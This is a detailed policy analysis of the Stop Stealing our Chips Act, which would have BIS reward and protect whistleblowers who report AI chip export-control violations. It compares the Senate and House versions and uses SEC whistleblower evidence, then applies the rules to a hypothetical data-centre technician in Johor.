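The Act probably isn't in the annual defence bill, which could have carried it into law. Eastland named only the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act as additions to the final package, and The Korea Times had listed the same three in the Senate's version in November. The final text was not public on 4 December, so the whistleblower provisions could still be in it. Otherwise the House would have to pass the Act before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The quickest way would be to approve the Senate's text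 unchanged and send it to the president. If the House passed its own version, the Senate would have to vote again.

### How a report would move through BIS

The text that passed, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The Treasury has a fund for paying awards | 90 days after enactment |
| BIS has a reward programme and a secure online portal | 120 days after enactment |
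| BIS decides whether a report is credible and, if so, opens a formal investigation | 60 days after receiving the report |
| BIS gives the informant a first update | 90 days after she submits the report |
| BIS gives further updates | At least every 90 days |
| BIS finishes the investigation | "Within a reasonable amount of time" |

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the portal would have to open by 30 April 2027. BIS could build a new portal or adapt an existing one. If a technician submitted a report through it on 1 May, BIS would have to judge the report by 30 June and write to her by 30 July.

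The update might tell her very little, because BIS could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one exists. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would have made BIS finish most investigations within 180 days, but the passed text has no such limit. Omitting the limit is realistic, because tracing servers through several countries can easily take longer than six months. But an informant who has lost her job could wait years without knowing whether anyone is working on her case.

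She could also report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer. Staying anonymous is harder if she wants an award, because BIS may demand her identity before paying. BIS can also pay only for information she submitted under penalty of perjury. Perhaps a lawyer could keep her signed statement until BIS needed it, but the Act lets BIS decide whether to allow that.

Commerce staff would have to keep her identity confidential unless the law required them to reveal it to a defendant in a public proceeding. They could share it with other US agencies, which would have the same duty, and with foreign law enforcement under whatever assurances the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate. BIS could therefore give her name to the Malaysian police when asking them to look for the servers in Johor.

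### What counts as original information

To qualify for an award, an informant must volunteer "original information" before any official asks for it. The information must come from her own knowledge or analysis, and BIS must not already know it from another source. It can't come only from a court or administrative hearing, a government report or the news, unless she was the source.

Because the definition includes analysis, an informant doesn't have to be an employee. An engineer who took apart a Huawei processor and recognised a diverted chip could qualify, as could a researcher who noticed that a company had imported far more servers than it had room for. But the researcher's conclusion would have to be new to BIS, and she couldn't check that in advance.

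An employee at Megaspeed would have faced the same problem in 2025, when BIS already suspected the company. A general warning would not have counted as original information, but the serial numbers of missing servers might have.

If a BIS agent questions a technician at a data centre before she has reported anything, her answers do not count as voluntary under the Act, and she would lose the award.

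### Who could be paid

Foreign citizens would qualify for awards, which matters because most diversion of AI chips takes place abroad. The bill would exclude federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list or on BIS's Denied Persons List or Entity List. The list exclusions apply only to people who are themselves listed, so an employee of Megaspeed could still claim an award even though her employer is on the Entity List.

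Compliance staff and auditors generally couldn't receive an award for what they learned in those roles. The wording is awkward. It excludes "an employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits" for the violator, which clearly describes an outside audit firm and probably also a company's own compliance department. These people could still qualify in any of three situations:

- they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm
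- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation into the misconduct
- at least 120 days had passed since they told their supervisor, the chief legal or compliance officer, or the audit committee

The exception for financial harm fits chip smuggling badly, because the main harm is to national security and the smuggler usually makes money. The other two exceptions would be more useful. If an auditor at Company-1 in the Super Micro case had found that the servers were dummies, she could have argued that somebody was obstructing an investigation. A member of Super Micro's own compliance team could have reported her suspicions internally and claimed an award by going to BIS four months later, if BIS did not already know of the team's suspicions by then.

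The same exceptions apply to people who obtained information by committing a crime. On a literal reading, someone who stole a colleague's password could become eligible by telling a supervisor what she found and waiting 120 days. IAPS, the think tank where Erich Grunewald works, supports the legislation in its brief *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* but suggests that this part may be too broad.

The Act has no separate exclusion for people who took part in the violation. A warehouse worker who had put false labels on servers could therefore apply, and BIS would decide whether to pay him. This possibility is worth keeping because people inside a smuggling scheme often have the best evidence. However, the Act gives them no immunity from prosecution, so a participant should talk to a criminal lawyer before using the portal. Someone who planned the scheme shouldn't profit from reporting it, and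 the final law could exclude planners from awards.

### The award and the fund

An award would be between 10 and 30 percent of the fine the government collects. BIS would set the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. If two people reported jointly, they would split the award equally.

A recent case gives an idea of the amounts. BIS reached a $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If a fine of that size had resulted from an informant's report, and the company had paid all of it, the award would have been between:

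10% × $95 million = $9.5 million

30% × $95 million = $28.5 million

If BIS had imposed the same fine on a Hong Kong shell company with an empty bank account, the whistleblower would have received nothing, because the 30 percent award would have been based on the money collected.

The passed text sets no minimum fine for an award, but it says only that BIS "may" pay one, so an informant could meet every condition and still get nothing. The U.S. House's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as Kean drafted it for introduction, would require BIS to pay, but only if the fine exceeded $1 million. The committee amended the bill in April, so some provisions in the last column may have changed.

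| | Senate bill, April 2025 | Senate text, May 2026 | House bill as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Must BIS pay an eligible informant? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes |
| Updates | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Limit on investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | A reasonable time | A reasonable time |
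| Sworn statement needed for an award | No | Yes | No |
| Lists that exclude an informant | Treasury's sanctions list | The same list and two BIS lists | The same three lists |
| Money left in the fund each year | Goes to the Treasury | Goes to the Treasury, except for estimated outstanding awards | The fund keeps at least $100 million |

The $1 million threshold would exclude some small diversions. The maximum legal fine for diverting two H100 servers would exceed it. But if a company disclosed an ordinary violation itself, the fine under BIS's penalty guidelines would exceed the threshold only if the company had diverted at least eight servers.

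The May 2026 text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It says the programme should reward information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but the awards clause mentions only fines and sets the award as a share of them. If BIS's agents used a tip to seize 12 smuggled servers worth $3.4 million and nobody paid a fine, the informant might receive nothing.

The fund would hold the fines that Commerce collects in cases that began with, or depended on, an informant's report. Fines from other cases wouldn't go into it, which weakens IAPS's argument that the fund would grow quickly because BIS already collects a median of $29 million a year. Until a tip first led to a fine, BIS would have to run the programme from its ordinary budget. After that, the programme would probably pay for itself. The largest possible award in the $95 million example would leave $66.5 million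 for running the portal, investigating reports and, eventually, the Treasury.

IAPS points out that the fund may receive civil penalties from BIS but not criminal penalties won by the Justice Department. A tip that led to a prosecution like the one over Super Micro's servers might therefore produce a large fine without adding any money to the fund.

### Protection against retaliation

The Act would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for a lawful report. She could sue directly in federal court and, if she won, get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She would have up to six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned or should have learned the relevant facts, but never more than ten. Employees of listed companies normally have only 180 days under the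 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. She would lose the protection if she knew her report was false.

The Senate's text has a serious gap. It forbids retaliation against a "whistleblower" for reporting a violation to her employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary. A court would probably read this the way the Supreme Court read the Dodd-Frank Act, which has the same structure. A technician fired for telling her manager about a violation would then have no claim unless she had also contacted BIS before she was fired.

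The House draft would close this gap by stating that the protection applies even if the employee never reports to Commerce. It would also forbid employers to impede anyone from communicating with Commerce about a possible violation, which would make it much harder to use a confidentiality agreement to keep an employee quiet. Both provisions would be worth adding to the Senate's text.

Neither version explicitly extends the ban on retaliation to workplaces abroad. Given the Siemens case, an American court would probably not apply the ban to a Malaysian employer. The Act would therefore offer a technician in Johor the prospect of an award without protecting her job.

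### Evidence from other reward programmes

The SEC's programme is the closest precedent. Grunewald wrote that it had paid informants more than $2.2 billion by June 2025. Since awards are 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, he calculated that informants had contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS gives a figure of over $6 billion for the past decade, which is slightly below that range and may count fewer cases. Both figures overstate what the rewards achieved, because the SEC would have won some of these cases anyway and some informants would have reported without being paid.

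In one of the largest cases, insiders revealed that the broker Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded three informants $83 million between them, 20 percent of that sum. The informants did well partly because Merrill could afford the penalty and had good reason to stay on good terms with its regulator.

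Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. According to its annual report, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 and received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two individuals.

Academic studies give a better idea of whether rewards change behaviour. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. It compared other industries with health care, where the government is often the customer and employees can therefore earn a share of the recovery under the False Claims Act. Employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent elsewhere, which suggests that money matters. But rewards were not assigned at random, and health care differs from other industries in other ways. For example, false bills may be easier for a nurse to recognise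 than a false valuation is for an accountant.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied deterrence in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The SEC's whistleblower reward programme covers practically every listed company, so there is no obvious control group. They used companies that had already faced whistleblower rewards under state laws, because the new programme should have changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the newly exposed ones became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud. The estimate depends on indirect measures, because undetected fraud can't be observed, but it is evidence that rewards can prevent violations as well as uncover them.

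IAPS adds that research has linked the SEC's programme to less insider trading and stronger compliance departments, but calls its effects understudied. None of this work concerns export controls. Listed companies last for decades and file accounts that researchers can check, while a smuggler's front company may exist for only a few months. The studies suggest that rewards would probably produce more good reports from employees of server makers, distributors and large cloud operators. They are much weaker evidence about the resellers and shell companies that often handle the chips afterwards.

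Tips can also come without payment. An anonymous report prompted the Singaporean fraud investigation mentioned earlier, which led to three arrests over servers worth $390 million, even though there was no BIS award to claim. IAPS takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. It also means that some future awards would go to people who would have reported anyway, though this costs the government little if a fine covers the award.

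### Could BIS handle the reports?

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers conducting checks abroad. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, said more money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers. BIS had about $191 million in funding in fiscal year 2025. IAPS reports a 23 percent increase for 2026, which would bring it to about $235 million.

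The Act would require BIS to open a formal investigation into every credible report, however small. Suppose the programme attracted 500 credible reports a year about sites abroad:

500 reports ÷ 11 officers ≈ 45 reports per officer a year

That is nearly one a week for each officer, on top of existing work. Agents in the United States could do some of this work by checking shipping records or questioning the American seller, but somebody has to visit the building to find out whether the racks are empty.

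IAPS answers that informants would bring better leads as well as more of them. This is plausible, because an officer with a list of 12 serial numbers and the day each server disappeared needs much less time than one who has to search a whole data centre. The SEC's experience also suggests that handling tips takes less work than their number implies, since two people sent more than half of them. BIS could ban someone who repeatedly submitted reports that weren't credible, although it couldn't easily enforce the ban against anonymous senders.

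People who report tax evasion to the Internal Revenue Service wait 11 years on average for their awards, according to Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*, and the backlog has discouraged others from reporting. An engineer who might lose her job this month would reasonably give little weight to an award 11 years away.

Congress has separately considered increasing BIS's capacity. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Markup of Various Measures 4.22.26* (2026) lists a bill to increase the number of export control officers and another to give BIS ten years to bring a case. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in June two senators proposed more funding for BIS. These measures would make the rewards more credible. The extra officers matter most, because a longer limitation period could also let investigations drag on.

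BIS could use the fund for general enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. This would help with staffing, but IAPS worries that BIS might then pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue. IAPS recommends spending the money only on awards and the programme's core work, including investigating reports. That restriction seems sensible, since the overload would occur in reviewing tips.

### False tips and staff who bypass their employer

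A large award could tempt people to exaggerate. The perjury rule should deter deliberate lies by someone in California, but it would do less to deter an informant in Shanghai whom US prosecutors can't easily reach. An anonymous sender who doesn't want an award needn't swear to anything. The main safeguard is that BIS would have to check a report before acting on it, and would pay an award only if the report led to a fine that was paid.

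Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. A technician who sees 12 empty slots may report a theft when the servers are at a repair shop. The report would embarrass the operator and take up some of its time, but it needn't do lasting harm if BIS asked for the repair records before taking stronger action.

Some critics of reward programmes fear that people would stage violations to collect the money. Grunewald points out that a group that shares its money would lose by doing this, because if its company paid a $10 million fine, the informant would get back at most $3 million. An employee could still profit by tricking her employer into a violation and reporting it, because the employer would pay the fine. Grunewald knew of no such case in comparable programmes. The risk seems small, but the Act makes it slightly larger than necessary by not excluding people who planned a violation from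 rewards.

The concern that rewards discourage internal reporting is harder to dismiss. IAPS says that in the 2021 fiscal year, three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, even though they could have earned millions by reporting externally. The SEC usually calculates this share for insiders who received awards, so it may not hold for everyone who sends a tip. But it suggests that many insiders still report internally when rewards are available.

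The SEC's rules help to achieve this by counting internal reporting in the informant's favour and by allowing her an award even if her company reports itself after her complaint. The Senate's text has no comparable rule. Suppose a technician tells her manager about missing servers, and the company promptly discloses the matter to BIS. When she contacts BIS a week later, it already knows her information "from any other source", so she may have lost her award because she told her employer first. The House draft makes an exception if she was the original source, which would largely solve the problem.

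Under the Senate's text, employee and employer could each lose by letting the other reach BIS first, since the company can also lose its credit for voluntary disclosure if an employee tips off BIS. That would produce fast reports, but it would also discourage employees from giving the company time to find an innocent explanation. A better rule would treat an employee's tip to BIS as made on the date of her internal report if she goes to BIS within 120 days, as the Justice Department's corporate programme does.

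### Waiting for a bigger fine

Since the maximum fine depends on the value of the shipments, an informant could earn more by letting a smuggling scheme grow. BIS could respond by giving a lower percentage to someone who waited, because it must consider how timely the information was. Take the 12-server example, in which the highest possible fine is $6.7 million, and suppose BIS pays 30 percent for an immediate report but only 10 percent for a late one:

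| | Highest fine | Share | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports after 12 servers | $6.7 million | 30% | $2.0 million |
| Waits until 24 servers have gone | $13.4 million | 10% | $1.3 million |
| Waits until 120 servers have gone | $67 million | 10% | $6.7 million |

A whistleblower who waits would get a smaller award if the scheme doubles in the meantime, but a larger one if it grows tenfold. Once BIS decides to pay, the 10 percent minimum limits how much it can reduce an award for delay. Under the Senate's text, BIS could refuse to pay at all, so it could announce in advance that it won't reward anyone who deliberately waited. The House draft would remove this option by making awards compulsory.

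Waiting is also risky because a colleague might report first or the company might disclose the violation, and in either case the informant would lose the award. In a large data centre with many potential witnesses, a rational informant would probably not wait long. Long delays are a greater danger in a small front company where only one bookkeeper knows what is going on.

### When nobody pays the fine

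Rewards have the least effect where smuggling is easiest. Grunewald calls this the most notable drawback, because many of the companies involved are small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia with no presence in the United States. BIS can fine such a company, but it may need a foreign government's help to collect the fine, and the company may not have the money. An employee who understands this has no financial reason to report.

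The problem is smaller for companies that depend on American goods. A cloud operator that wants to keep buying and repairing Nvidia chips has a strong reason to pay a fine, even if all its assets are in Malaysia. Grunewald and IAPS also point out that server makers and distributors are often based in the United States or do substantial business there. IAPS gives the example of TSMC, whose possible $1 billion fine could have produced a $300 million award.

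These incentives would influence what people report. A driver who knows that a reseller sent servers to Shenzhen would earn nothing if the reseller had no money. If he also had evidence that an American distributor knew where the servers were going, he might earn millions. The incentive to report large companies is useful for BIS, because they can do more to prevent diversion than the driver's employer can. But BIS would get fewer tips about the last part of the route, where it most needs to find the chips.

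Peters suggested at the February hearing that penalties might begin at four times the value of an unlawful transaction. This would double the largest possible awards when the violator can pay, but whistleblowers would still receive nothing if the violator has no money.

A fixed payment would work better for these cases. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced up-front awards of $10,000 to $30,000 for fraud tips, which it can pay once it has obtained and unsealed criminal charges, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). The informant can still claim a larger award later. The programme initially covers health care fraud and fraud involving certain government benefits, so a report about false papers for a chip shipment wouldn't qualify. The Treasury has committed $25 million to the programme, enough for at least 800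 awards if all of it went to informants.

BIS could offer something similar for information that allowed it to recover chips or add a smuggler to the Entity List. The sum would be small compared with the value of the hidden servers, which are worth $280,000 each. It would be trivial for an executive but could equal a year's pay or more for a warehouse worker in Southeast Asia. BIS wouldn't have a fine from the case to fund the payment, so Congress would have to provide the money or let BIS use fines from other cases.

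### What the Act would offer the technician in Johor

The technician could qualify even though she is not an American citizen. She counted servers as part of a stock-take, and BIS might treat the count as an internal audit. If so, she could rely on the 120-day exception, because the period began when she told her manager. She could also argue that his order to drop the matter was obstruction, but this is a weaker argument because no investigation had begun.

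Her award would depend on who took the servers, which she can't tell from the empty racks. If the operator had sold them to China, BIS could fine it up to $6.7 million, and she could receive between $670,000 and $2 million. The operator would probably pay, since it needs American chips to stay in business. If a thief had sold them through a shell company, the operator might have broken no export rule and BIS might collect nothing.

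Suppose she would lose $40,000 in wages if the operator dismissed her. Even the smallest award in the first case would make reporting worthwhile if her chance of getting it were above 6 percent:

$40,000 ÷ $670,000 ≈ 6%

The SEC's record suggests that an average tip has much worse odds. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 11,000 tips, excluding more than 14,000 sent by two people, and paid awards to 47 people, or 0.4 percent of that number. The comparison is rough because most of those awards came from older tips. With serial numbers, dates and photographs of altered labels, her report would be much better than average, but it is hard to say whether it would be 15 times as likely to earn an award. The possibility of an award would at least make it easier to find a lawyer who would work for a share of it.

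Malaysian law protects reports to customs or the police but not to BIS, so she would best protect her job by going to one of them. But if customs passed her information to BIS before she contacted BIS herself, BIS would have it from another source, and the Senate's text might deny her the award. The House draft would treat her as the original source, which is another reason to prefer its definition.

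The pending legislation also gives her a reason to wait. The House draft would cover past violations only if the informant reported after the Act became law, and the Senate's text doesn't settle the point. But if she waited in December 2026, she would risk losing evidence for an award that Congress might never create, since the operator's cameras could overwrite the footage within weeks. She would do better to report to customs or the police now and ask a lawyer how to preserve any later claim. If Congress does pass the Act, it should cover people who reported before it took effect, so that nobody loses an award by reporting early.
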